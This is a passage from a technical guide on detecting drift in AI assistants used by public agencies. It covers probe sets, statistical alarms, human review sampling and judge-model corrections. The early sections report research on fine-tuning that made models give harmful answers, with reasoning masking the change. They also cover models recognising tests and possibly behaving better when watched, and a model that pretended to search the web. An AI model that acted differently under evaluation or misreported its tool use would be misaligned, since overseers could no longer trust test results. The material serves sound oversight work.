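When 75% of the data was harmful, a test of Qwen with reasoning on would have found no change. The test's equivalence bound was 3 points, tight enough to reassure most agencies. Yet with reasoning off, Qwen gave harmful answers to 42% of the medical questions. Llama, which has no reasoning mode, behaved much like Qwen with reasoning off. At the same share of harmful data, its self-interest score had fallen by 19 points and 26% of its medical answers were harmful. The true rates of harmful medical answers are probably higher than those in the table, because the judge recognised only 77% of medical answers known to be harmful.

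A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run at 75% harmful data, self-interest fell by 21 points when the model answered without reasoning, but by only 5 when it could first write up to 256 tokens of reasoning, although it usually ran out of space before finishing. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with rows of dots or a repeated sentence, the fall was about 15 points, against 23 with no text before the answer. This suggests that any text before the answer may reduce the fall, but the effect of the filler was within the noise in three of four comparisons.

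The model did not seem to plan bad answers and then conceal them, since fewer than 2% of its replies combined unacceptable reasoning with an acceptable answer. One likely explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also give the supplier's original safety training more chance to take effect.

Training on correct advice also lowered the rate at which the models refused harmful requests, by 19 percentage points for Llama and 31 points for Qwen with reasoning off, compared with the original models. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, but they are relevant to any agency that trains a model on its own case files, as the Colorado project did. Such an agency should also test behaviour unrelated to the task.

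Kaplan tested models far smaller than those most agencies would buy, and did not test any supplier's update. Most of the harmful shares had only one training run. With reasoning on, Kaplan ran the altered copies and the comparison copy on different servers, so differences of up to 3 points in that column mean little. The gap between 2% and 42% is much too large for the change of server to explain. Nobody knows whether reasoning hides changes as completely in larger models, or whether it would hide an ordinary decline in the accuracy of benefits answers.

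Even so, the result is a strong reason to run the probe set with the same settings as the live service. A company can reduce the default reasoning effort to save time, as Claude Code's users saw in March 2026. An agency that tested at a higher setting than its live assistant uses would have no evidence about the answers claimants receive. If the agency might later shorten or switch off reasoning, for instance to cope with a surge in claims, it should test that setting in advance.

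### Whether a model recognises the test

A probe set is useful only if the assistant treats its questions as it would treat real ones, but models can often tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in nine leading models, using 1,000 transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that those models scored up to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing. Li and colleagues then tested 12 more recent models on a new collection of 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

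These studies asked models directly whether a transcript came from a test, so they show whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they do so unprompted while they work. Unprompted recognition is also hard to detect from a model's replies. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a difference between test prompts and real ones in the internal calculations of all six open-weight models examined. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts contained no sign that the model had recognised the test. Searching replies for phrases like "this is a test" will therefore tell an agency little about whether a model has recognised one.

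Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is more disputed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that such recognition has already influenced the results of tests for misaligned behaviour. Heidari and colleagues also describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one of Anthropic's models because the model mentioned being tested so often. According to Kaplan's summary, however, Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that stating that they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do.

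Kaplan's results also suggest that a question's resemblance to a test has a small effect on the answers. Two judge models rated the test questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. But across the 30 self-interest questions, answers to those that looked most like a test changed no more and no less than answers to the others. The unaltered model mentioned being tested in its reasoning on 11% to 15% of questions. When Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical answers earlier in the conversation, mentions rose to 75%, but the answers did not become measurably worse. These results are useful evidence about models that changed as a side effect of training, but they can't rule out that another model would deliberately behave better in a test. Kaplan also had no real users' questions for comparison.

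If an assistant recognises every test and is slightly more careful each time, the extra care affects both scores and mostly cancels out when they are compared. The comparison becomes misleading if the assistant's ability to recognise tests changes between runs. The results from *EvalDetectBench* suggest that this could happen when a supplier replaces a model with a newer one. The new model might then score higher on the probe set without serving claimants any better. It is unknown how likely this is for benefits questions, because these studies looked at recognition itself or at harmful and deceptive behaviour, not at whether a model gets an eligibility rule right.

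### Adding real cases

An agency can make its test harder to recognise by including real requests from its own log. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a real conversation with identifying details removed, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has a new model write the next reply. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from standard tests as tests, but only 5.12% of the replayed conversations, close to the 5.38% for real use. GPT-5.2 seemed to recognise the standard tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

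The replayed conversations also helped to predict how the next model would behave in service. They gave the right direction of change for 12 of the 13 types of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times as common or as rare, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts. But the method did not predict GPT-5.4's rates better overall than assuming that they would stay the same, partly because many of them hardly changed. It also greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would pretend to search the web while using the browser as a calculator, predicting 1.7 of every 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. An agency should therefore replay cases through the same version of the whole assistant that claimants use.

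A benefits agency could draw 100 recent requests at random and remove names and addresses, but keep the facts that determine the answer, such as age and household size. Staff could then write reference answers, or compare the assistant's new replies with the logged ones without knowing which is which. If the new replies are worse on the real requests but not on the written questions, one possible reason is that the assistant recognises the written questions. The real requests may also cover topics that the written set lacks, so the agency should compare results within the same topic before concluding this.

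Real cases go out of date as claimants' questions change, but replacing them all before each run would lose the advantage of pairing. A compromise is to keep each batch for several runs and replace a quarter of the cases at a time. Each comparison then uses only the cases that both runs share.

A service that hasn't launched has no conversations to replay. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead used a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Predictions from it were on average within about a factor of three of the real rates of misbehaviour. This is too rough to detect a fall from 90% to 85%, and a general collection is unlikely to contain many questions about one state's benefits. Letters, emails and call transcripts from the agency's existing service would be closer to what the assistant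 will receive.

The public conversations worked much worse for behaviour linked to tool use, where the errors were about 37 times as large. Tools also make an agency's own cases harder to replay. A replay must not update a case file or send a letter a second time, but the model still needs a realistic response from each tool. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the relevant files and records of earlier tool responses. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair, one real and one simulated, then chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to guessing. When the imitating model did not have this material, the error rate was only 11.6%.

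## Statistical alarms on live inputs and outputs

Live messages, unlike a probe set, can show that different people have started to contact the service. They arrive every day, and an agency can track what people ask and what kind of answer they get long before anyone has checked whether the answers were right.

Such tracking can miss drift caused by a rule change. After the SNAP age limit rose, an assistant could have kept giving the same answers to the same questions, and charts of both would have looked unchanged even though the answers were now wrong. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) makes the general point that methods without access to correct answers can't detect a change in which answer is right if the inputs look the same.

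### The population stability index

Banks use the population stability index to check whether current customers still resemble the people whose records went into a credit-scoring model. An agency could use it to compare the topics people ask about. If qᵢ is topic i's share of messages in the baseline period and pᵢ is its share now, the index is

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

In the earlier example, simple questions fell from 80% to 50% and hard ones rose from 20% to 50%. This gives

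(0.5 − 0.8) × ln(0.5 / 0.8) + (0.5 − 0.2) × ln(0.5 / 0.2) = 0.141 + 0.275 = 0.416.

By convention, an index below 0.1 indicates little change and one above 0.25 a large shift, though *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, puts the upper cut-off at 0.2. The example's value of 0.42 is a large shift by either rule, and the shift raised the error rate from 10% to 17.5%. If the assistant had been equally good at simple and hard questions, the index would still have been 0.42, but the error rate would not have changed.

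These cut-offs are the same however many messages the agency has. Even if nothing has changed, random variation gives an average index of roughly the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of messages. With ten groups and 50 messages, that is already 0.18. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, drew 30 daily batches from the same census data that served as the reference, so every alarm was false. With a cut-off of 0.2, the index gave an alarm on all 30 days at 50 cases a day, on about 12 days at 150, and on fewer than 2 at 200. A small office should therefore calculate the index weekly or monthly. It can also set its own cut-off by drawing many samples from the baseline period, each the size of its usual batch, and finding the index value that only 1% of them exceed.

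The index can also rise because the agency changes how it records messages. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from lending, in which a new lender runs credit checks on everyone for marketing. This adds an enquiry to each person's record, although nobody has become a greater risk. A redesigned web form that makes people choose a topic from a menu could have a similar effect on an agency's figures. Questions about a new benefit have a baseline share of zero, so the formula would divide by zero. The agency can put these questions in an "other" group and read the messages when that group grows.

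### Tests on the text itself

A topic count can miss changes within a topic, such as more people writing in another language. To compare the messages themselves, the agency can use a language model to turn each one into a list of several hundred numbers (an embedding), so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The agency then trains a simple classifier to tell baseline messages from recent ones and tests it on messages not used in training.

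If the test contains 100 old and 100 new messages, guessing gets about half of them right. A classifier that gets 120 right has probably found a real difference, since guessing would do that well only about 0.3% of the time. The accuracy also indicates how large the shift is. If the mix of simple and hard questions moves from 80/20 to 50/50, a classifier that used only question difficulty could be right at most 65% of the time. It would label every hard question new and every simple one old, which would be correct for 50% of the new messages and 80% of the old ones.

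A classifier can also tell new messages from old for trivial reasons, such as a new greeting in the web form or the name of the month. Someone should therefore read the messages it most confidently labels as new. *Failing Loudly* (2018), an early comparison of methods for detecting shifts, also aims to pick out the cases most typical of the new data.

Maximum mean discrepancy compares the two sets of embeddings without training a classifier. It applies a fixed measure of similarity to pairs of messages:

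MMD² = average similarity of two old messages + average similarity of two new messages − 2 × average similarity of an old and a new message.

The result is close to zero if old and new messages are alike, and larger if messages resemble others from their own period more than those from the other period. As with the log-probability test, shuffling the messages between the two periods shows how large a value chance can produce. The comparison can use all the messages, since none are needed for training, but the fixed measure can't adapt to the change that has happened. When Singh shifted only people's ages in the census data, this method with its default settings detected almost nothing. A test that compared one feature at a time raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with the shift.

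These comparisons can need a lot of data. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, increased the share of male patients in samples of chest X-rays. With 500 images, a discrepancy test found no significant difference at any size of increase, but with 4,000 it detected a 40% increase. The amount of data needed may differ for text, but an office that receives 50 messages a day would need 80 days to collect 4,000.

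### What to count in the answers

The agency can also count features of the assistant's answers. A change in any of these signals can have harmless causes as well as worrying ones.

| Signal | What may have caused a change | What the count leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | A stricter filter, a new model, or more questions outside the service's scope | Whether the assistant should have answered |
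| Referrals to staff | Harder questions or a more cautious assistant | Whether the right cases reached a person |
| Urgency level in triage | Sicker patients, or a different rating for the same symptoms | Whether the right patients are in the top category |
| Share advised to apply | A new benefit, a publicity campaign or a misread rule | Whether those people qualify |
| Citations of withdrawn pages | An out-of-date index | Whether the answer is wrong, since old rules can still apply to old claims |

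Citations of withdrawn pages are the closest to direct evidence of a fault, and the agency can count them by comparing the links in its log with a list of withdrawn pages. The other signals are easier to interpret when broken down by topic. If referrals rise from 10% to 13% overall but stay level within every topic, the rise comes from a change in the mix of questions rather than in how the assistant handles them.

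A warning signal can fall while the danger remains. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes an intensive-care model that predicts circulatory failure. Among patients within eight hours of this failure, the average risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as their latest blood lactate result became older. The model partly used a recent test as a sign that clinicians were worried, so a lower score could mean only that nobody had repeated the test.

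Counting refusals in free text may require a judge model, which can itself change. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items, so any lasting change in their scores must come from the judge. In Li's tests, this method detected a switch from one version of Google's Gemini to another in all 60 runs.

### The cumulative sum chart

A small rise in referrals can be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation on any one day. A cumulative sum chart adds up the daily excesses until they are too large to ignore. Each day, the agency calculates

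S = max(0, previous S + today's value − baseline − allowance)

and investigates if S goes above a limit. The allowance is the excess that the agency is willing to disregard. Resetting negative totals to zero prevents a run of low days from masking a later rise. In this example, the baseline is 10%, the allowance is 1 percentage point and the limit is 5 points.

| Day | Share referred to staff | Added to S | S |
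|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 12% | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 9% | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 13% | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | 13% | +2 | 4 |
| 6 | 13% | +2 | 6 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the third day at 13%. With 400 requests a day, a share of 13% or more would occur on about 3% of days even if the true rate were still 10%, so one day at that level is weak evidence of a change, and three in a row are much stronger evidence. To detect falls as well, the agency needs a second chart that adds up how far each day's value is below the baseline.

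A lower limit gives earlier alarms but more false ones. The statistical software company SAS describes how to choose the limit and allowance by their average run length, the expected number of samples before an alarm. The average run length should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. The approximate figures below are for 400 independent requests a day and an allowance of 1 point.

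| Limit | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after a rise to 13% | Average delay after a rise to 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2 months | 2 days | 10 days |
| 5 points | 1 year | 3 days | 20 days |
| 8 points | Over 10 years | 5 days | 40 days |

An alarm limit that suits one service may not suit another. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, tested a cumulative sum chart on three groups of simulated runs with deliberately introduced shifts. The chart detected 40 of 48 shifts, after an average of about 3,000 patients, and gave 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one group, for which the limit was too low, while seven of the eight missed shifts came from another, for which the same limit was too high. An agency should test its own limit on several months of stable data, then on the same data with an artificial rise added.

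### Tests that allow for repeated looks

An ordinary significance test controls the false-alarm rate only for a single use. If an agency runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on each day's new data, it should expect about 18 false alarms a year and has a 79% chance of at least one in any 30 days. Retesting a rolling window after every new observation has the same problem. When Li did this with scores from an unchanged judge model, 75% of the runs produced a false alarm. In runs where the judge changed, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

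Sequential tests keep their guaranteed limit on false alarms however often the agency checks the results. Some work like a series of bets, an approach that *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) applies to the outputs of language models. To test whether referrals have risen above 10%, the agency starts with an imaginary stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 1.3 after each request that the assistant refers to staff, and by 0.967 after each one that it doesn't. Each multiplier is the probability of that outcome at a referral rate of 13% divided by its probability at 10% (13/10 and 87/90).

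If the true rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.3 + 0.9 × 0.967 = 1, so the bets make no profit on average. The stake therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the agency can check it after every request and treat 20 as an alarm without raising the overall risk of a false alarm above 5%. If the rate were 13% from the start, the stake would reach 20 after about 650 requests, or less than two days at 400 a day.

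This simple version is poor at detecting later changes. After a stable month, the stake would be so small that it would take about four weeks at 13% to return to 1. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that places a new stake of 1 at every observation and adds up all the stakes. The guarantee is then that the average number of observations before a false alarm is at least the alarm threshold. A threshold of 12,000 would mean an average wait of at least 12,000 requests, or 30 days at 400 a day.

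Their method also bases each bet on the data so far, so the agency doesn't have to specify in advance what change to look for. The guarantee still holds because each bet is fixed before the next observation arrives. It is approximate in practice because the method estimates normal behaviour from a sample, though a sample of 30 observations was enough in the researchers' simulations.

Zhou and colleagues tested statistical alarms on clinical notes from the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI scribe drafts notes for rheumatologists to correct. The supplier updated its model on 25 February 2026 but disclosed only the date. The researchers compared how doctors had edited 300 drafts before the update and 190 after it. Methods that learned what to look for detected the change faster than methods with a fixed measure. The fastest used embeddings, alone or with yes-or-no questions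 that a language model proposed, such as whether the doctor had removed irrelevant content. The questions alone were slower, but hospital staff found them more useful because they indicated what had changed. After the update, doctors had less restructuring and cutting to do, and many reported that the notes had improved. The test used streams sampled from past notes, so it doesn't show how long live detection would have taken.

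### Seasons and deadlines

Some changes recur every year, such as a rush of questions before a renewal deadline or sicker patients during a flu outbreak. England's public health service has long dealt with such patterns in its daily counts of family-doctor consultations, emergency visits and calls to the NHS 111 helpline. Its alarm model accounts for the day of the week, bank holidays, the month and the total volume of data, as *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems* explains.

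An agency can do the same by replacing the fixed baseline in the cumulative sum with the value it expects for that day. If referrals normally reach 14% in the week before a deadline, a rate of 14% that week should not raise S. A new assistant has no previous year to compare with, but records of phone calls and letters can show when enquiries about each topic usually rise.

Updating the baseline too readily can hide gradual drift. Suppose referrals rise by half a point every month and the agency resets its baseline to the previous month's average. Each month's excess is smaller than the 1-point allowance, so the chart may never give an alarm, even though referrals rise by 6 points in a year. The agency should therefore keep one chart with the original baseline, adjusted only for known seasonal patterns.

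### Small groups and many charts

An overall chart, like an overall score, can miss a problem in one group. Li simulated a mild fall in quality within a single topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the fall, but one that pooled all topics never did, even when a strong judge model scored 30% of the items.

Separate charts are noisier, however. *A global log for medical AI* describes an intensive-care study that tracked the difference in the model's accuracy between men and women. The cumulative sum for this difference briefly reached 0.231, just above the warning level of 0.225, then fell again. The paper attributes the rise to small numbers of patients in some periods rather than a lasting change.

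If a group sends only 20 of the 400 daily requests, its daily referral share typically varies by nearly 7 percentage points by chance, compared with 1.5 for the whole service. The agency could update that group's chart after every 400 requests from the group instead of daily. The chart would then be as reliable as the overall one, but each update would take 20 days, and a rise to 13% would go undetected for about two months. For a group at high risk of harm, reviewing more of its cases by hand would be better.

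As with separate topic scores, each additional chart adds false alarms. If an agency has 20 independent charts that each give one false alarm a year, it would have to raise each limit from 5 points to about 8.6 to bring the total down to one a year. The average delay in detecting a rise to 13% would then grow from three days to five, and the delay for a rise to 11% would grow from 20 days to about 45. The Bonferroni correction, a common way to make this adjustment, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Singh concludes that it greatly reduces false alarms with some loss of sensitivity. But the paper's detailed false-alarm counts are identical with and without the correction, so they don't support the claim that it reduces false alarms.

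Running many charts at once can create a lot of work, as the English surveillance system shows. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019) examined 67,505 alarms from 2013 to 2015. The system analysed more than 12,000 series a day and produced about 100 alarms, all of which staff had to assess, even though each series gave an alarm only about once every four months on average. One alarm in 1,000 led to public health action, and another six in 1,000 led to further monitoring.

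An analyst first scored each alarm by its size, whether it was a repeat, whether it went against the national trend, and whether several data sources showed it at once. A consultant epidemiologist then reviewed the high-scoring alarms. When the researchers trained a program to predict the staff's decisions, it identified only 51.5% of the alarms that had led to action, so it could not have replaced the staff. A benefits agency could use similar criteria. For example, a rise in referrals deserves more attention if citations of withdrawn pages rise on the same day, or if it affects one topic while the others stay level.

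### Shifts without harm, and harm without a visible shift

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for testing separately whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount. The second test requires correct answers for comparison, which often arrive late or are expensive to obtain. Their proposal covers predictive models and deliberately excludes language models, but the distinction applies to both.

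A shift in a model's inputs and outputs doesn't always change its average accuracy. Kore and colleagues examined 239,235 chest X-rays from three hospital sites near Toronto. During the first wave of Covid-19, their test detected a shift in the images and the model's outputs, with some delay, but the model's average accuracy across 14 conditions hardly changed. In a separate experiment that changed the mix of patients from two hospital sites, results for individual conditions moved more than the average, so a stable average doesn't rule out harm to some patients.

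At Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, a monitor on the inputs of a hospitalisation-risk model detected a change in the results of one blood test. The cause was a new testing kit that the laboratories had adopted in March 2023. According to *A global log for medical AI*, the effect on patients would have been small: after 18 months, the risk scores of about 1% of patients would have shifted by more than one percentage point. The alarm was still useful because it led to the cause, and a similar change in a test with more weight in the model could have had a larger effect.

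In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), an input shift coincided with worse predictions for some patients. The study covers 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicted whether a patient would die within two weeks. When one hospital changed how often it ordered a heart-failure blood test, the monitor detected a shift, and accuracy for patients with diseases of the nervous system fell by 0.26 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The monitor detected no shift when two hospitals upgraded another heart test. Detection also depended on the period examined, since comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier data showed no shift, but 14-day windows showed one in April 2020.

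Performance can also fall for reasons that do not appear in the model's inputs. Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, uses a model to predict which patients will miss appointments. During severe weather, missed appointments rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points, and the model's accuracy fell from 0.646 by up to 0.084. A monitor on the booking data would probably have shown little, because the weather kept patients away without changing who had booked.

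There is much less evidence on language models in live public services. *A global log for medical AI* includes a three-month trial in San Diego of a model that extracts information about sepsis care from patients' records. The trial found no sign of a shift from month to month, but with only 48 patients it could easily have missed one. More broadly, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry publications, found only two sources that monitored changes in the relation between inputs and correct outcomes.

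*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tries to measure harm more directly by training a second model to predict the first model's errors, then testing whether the predicted errors have increased. In experiments on real datasets, the method kept false alarms under control even though the predictions were imperfect. After a benefits reform, however, an error predictor trained on cases under the old rules could rate an assistant's outdated answer as safe until staff had marked some recent answers against the new rules.

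## Estimating the live error rate from a small reviewed sample

The most direct way to estimate how often an assistant is wrong in live use is to have qualified staff mark a random sample of its answers. Such a sample reflects the questions people asked, the answers they got and the rules that applied. A probe set covers only questions the agency chose, and counts of refusals or referrals don't measure errors.

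Suppose an assistant gives 20,000 answers in a month, and staff review 400 and find 32 wrong. The estimated error rate is 8%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 400) = 2.7 percentage points,

so the true rate is probably between 5.3% and 10.7%. The margin depends on how many answers staff review and hardly at all on how many the assistant gives, so a national service needs about the same sample as a county office. Comparing two months is harder because both estimates are uncertain. With 400 reviews a month, an agency has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 8% to about 14%. With 2,000, it could detect a rise to about 10.6%. An agency that can afford only 400 a month can pool five months, but then learns of the rise later.

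Reviewers should not know which month or version an answer comes from, because someone who has heard that the supplier just replaced the model may look harder for faults. As with a probe set, including baseline answers that were reviewed earlier shows whether standards have changed. If today's reviewers find errors in 12% of the baseline answers and the earlier reviewers found errors in 8%, the marking has become stricter. Blinding is rarely complete, because reviewers have to know which date's rules apply, and that date often reveals the period.

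It also helps to record how serious each error is. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an oncologist read a model's answers in random order, without seeing the reference labels, and separated errors that could affect a patient's care from harmless ones. Part of the review covered the 78 answers, out of 1,664, that an automated grader had marked wrong. A reviewer who reads only the answers marked wrong can't find errors that the grader missed.

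### Complaints and flagged cases

Complaints are cheaper to collect than reviews, but their number depends on more than the error rate. If 1,600 of the 20,000 answers are wrong and 2% of the people affected complain, the agency receives 32 complaints. A more visible complaint button could double that number even if the assistant didn't change. People also complain only about errors they notice, so the SNAP client in the logging example had no reason to complain until a reviewer stopped her benefits four months later.

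Cases flagged by a filter or a caseworker have a similar weakness. If a filter becomes more cautious and flags twice as many answers, the share of flagged answers that are wrong will probably fall, even though the assistant's answers have not changed. Publicity is another source of bias. An attendee at one of the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that the incidents people monitor are "so dependent on news coverage".

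Complaints and flags are still a good way to discover kinds of failure nobody thought to test for. A single complaint about a dangerous triage answer can justify immediate action, whatever the overall error rate.

### Reviewing more answers from risky groups

Suppose 2,000 of the month's answers concern the loss of benefits, where errors do most harm, and 26% of these are wrong, compared with 6% of the other 18,000. A random sample of 400 answers would include only about 40 of the high-risk ones, and the margin of error for that group would be almost 14 percentage points. The agency can instead review 200 answers from each group.

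| | Answers given | Reviewed | Found wrong | Each reviewed answer represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of benefits | 2,000 | 200 | 52 | 10 answers | 520 |
| Other topics | 18,000 | 200 | 12 | 90 answers | 1,080 |
| Total | 20,000 | 400 | 64 | | 1,600 (8%) |

Errors appear in 64 of the 400 reviewed answers, or 16%, which is twice the true rate. Reweighting corrects this by counting each reviewed answer in proportion to the number of answers it represents. The margin of error for the high-risk group falls from 14 points to 6, while the margin for the whole service grows slightly, from 2.7 to 3.0. If the agency cared only about the overall rate, reviewing about 70 high-risk answers and 330 others would give the smallest margin, 2.5 points.

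The agency has to record each answer's chance of selection, or it can't calculate the weights later. If it changes the mix of reviews without reweighting, the raw error rate will change even if the assistant's behaviour hasn't. Weighting can't correct for a group with no chance of selection, such as paper claims that never reach the log.

### When reviewers disagree

Human reviewers make mistakes as well. Suppose the true error rate is 8%, and a reviewer misses one wrong answer in ten and marks 3% of correct answers as wrong. The measured rate is then 10%. If a stricter colleague takes over and marks 6% of correct answers as wrong, the measured rate rises to almost 13%. To keep such a change from looking like drift, the agency should give each reviewer a random share of the answers from every period, and have two people mark some of the answers independently.

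The share of answers on which two reviewers agree can be misleading when errors are rare. If each marks 8% of answers wrong purely at random, they will still agree on 85%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Reviewers who agree on 94% of answers have a kappa of (0.94 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.59. This means that of every eight answers one reviewer marks wrong, the other marks five wrong. A third person can settle the disagreements, but the agency should keep the original marks, because a growing number of disagreements may mean that a rule has become unclear.

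*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a commercial service that uses disagreement among human reviewers to set a tolerance for a judge model. Each week, several people mark about 300 texts that a model wrote to explain recommendations. The company measures how closely the judge and each reviewer agree with the majority verdict, and accepts the judge if its agreement falls within the reviewers' range. Texts that people find hard widen the range, so the judge isn't penalised for them, but careless reviewing would widen it too.

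### Adding a judge model

A judge model can mark all 20,000 answers, but the raw error rate it gives may be badly wrong. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a judge classed 44% of 120 clinical answers as unsafe, while the majority of human reviewers classed only 6.7% as unsafe. The judge flagged every answer the reviewers considered unsafe, but about 85% of its flags were false.

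Prediction-powered inference uses the human reviews to correct the judge:

estimate = judge's rate on all answers + (human rate − judge's rate on the reviewed answers).

If the judge finds errors in 6% of the month's 20,000 answers, and in 5% of the 400 reviewed answers where humans find 8%, the estimated error rate is 6% + (8% − 5%) = 9%. This is higher than the human figure of 8% because the judge found fewer errors in the sample (5%) than in the whole month (6%), which suggests that the sampled answers happened to be slightly better than average.

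The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and human reviewers agree about individual answers. Suppose the judge marked 20 of the 400 answers wrong, and humans agreed about 17 of these but found 15 other errors. The margin of error is then about 2.1 points, compared with 2.7 without the judge. If humans had agreed about only 10 and found 22 others, the margin would be 2.8, slightly worse than not using the judge. A refined version of the method avoids this loss by giving the judge's contribution a weight between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 for a poor judge. In the first example the best weight is about 0.8, which makes the estimate 8.8%.

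Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for what the judge is worth. With n human reviews, N answers in total and a correlation ρ between human and judge marks, the effective number of human reviews is

n / (1 − ρ² (1 − n/N)).

In the example, ρ² is about 0.42, so the 400 reviews give an estimate as precise as about 680 reviews would without the judge. Arawjo's simulations suggest a minimum target of about 0.6 for the kappa between judge and humans, at which each human review is worth roughly 1.5 reviews without the judge. Below a kappa of about 0.4, the judge isn't worth using.

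*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) calculates how many human reviews an agency needs. If ρ² is 0.7, 65 human reviews and 2,000 judged answers are as precise as 200 human reviews alone. Even with unlimited judged answers, the agency would still need 60 human reviews. Human reviews are most useful where the judge is weak. In one of Kim's examples, the answers fall into two equal groups, with ρ² at 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The best plan needs 94 human reviews, about two-thirds of them in the second group, while a plan that concentrates on the first group needs 195.

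A ρ² of 0.7 may be optimistic. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of human labels needed, and found smaller reductions in practice. An agency can give its judge an advantage over the assistant by supplying the current policy page or a reference answer, though for most live questions someone would have to write the reference answer first.

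### What the correction assumes

The correction is valid only if the reviewed answers are a random sample, or a weighted one, of the answers the agency wants to know about. Missing reviews can break this condition. In one part of the clinical study, the researchers dropped 21 of 90 answers because they were cut off or impossible to judge. These answers came disproportionately from groups that the judges had called unsafe. An agency should count such answers and show how much the estimate would change if all of them were wrong.

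The agency also should not use the same reviews both to adjust the judge's instructions and to calculate the correction. The judge would then agree with humans more often on those 400 answers than on the other 19,600, and the correction would be too small.

Reusing last year's human reviews can hide drift. The judge in the example flags 53% of wrong answers and 0.8% of correct ones. If the true error rate doubles from 8% to 16%, the share of answers it flags rises only from 5% to 9.2%. Adding last year's 3-point difference between the two rates gives an estimate of 12.2%, so the agency would see only about half of the increase.

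Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, favour an older correction from medical testing that avoids this problem:

error rate = (judge's rate − share of correct answers it faults) / (share of wrong answers it catches − share of correct answers it faults).

Here it gives (9.2 − 0.8) / (53 − 0.8), or 16%. But the older method assumes that the judge detects errors equally well in every period, which may not hold after a model change. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate than the second, but the raw judge scores put it 12.7 points behind, and applying one shared correction to both models widened that gap to 33 points. Correcting each model with its own human labels put the first model ahead, but overstated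 its lead at 14.9 points. This is an extreme case, because the judge barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones for the first model. Still, an agency should have staff review fresh answers whenever the supplier changes the model.

### When the judge changes

If the supplier updates the judge, the existing human reviews remain usable, but the new judge has to mark every answer, including the reviewed ones. Suppose the new judge is stricter and finds errors in 9% of all answers and 8% of the reviewed ones. The estimate is 9% + (8% − 8%) = 9%, as before. If the agency kept the old judge's difference of 3 points, it would get 12% and might start looking for a fault in an assistant that hadn't changed.

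The fixed, human-labelled set that Li uses can show when this has happened, even if only the judge's instructions have changed. When new instructions made the judge stricter, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. Li also shows that the judge must rescore the fixed set often enough for the alarm on that set to come before, or soon after, the alarm on the live answers. If it comes later, the agency will blame the assistant for a change in the judge.

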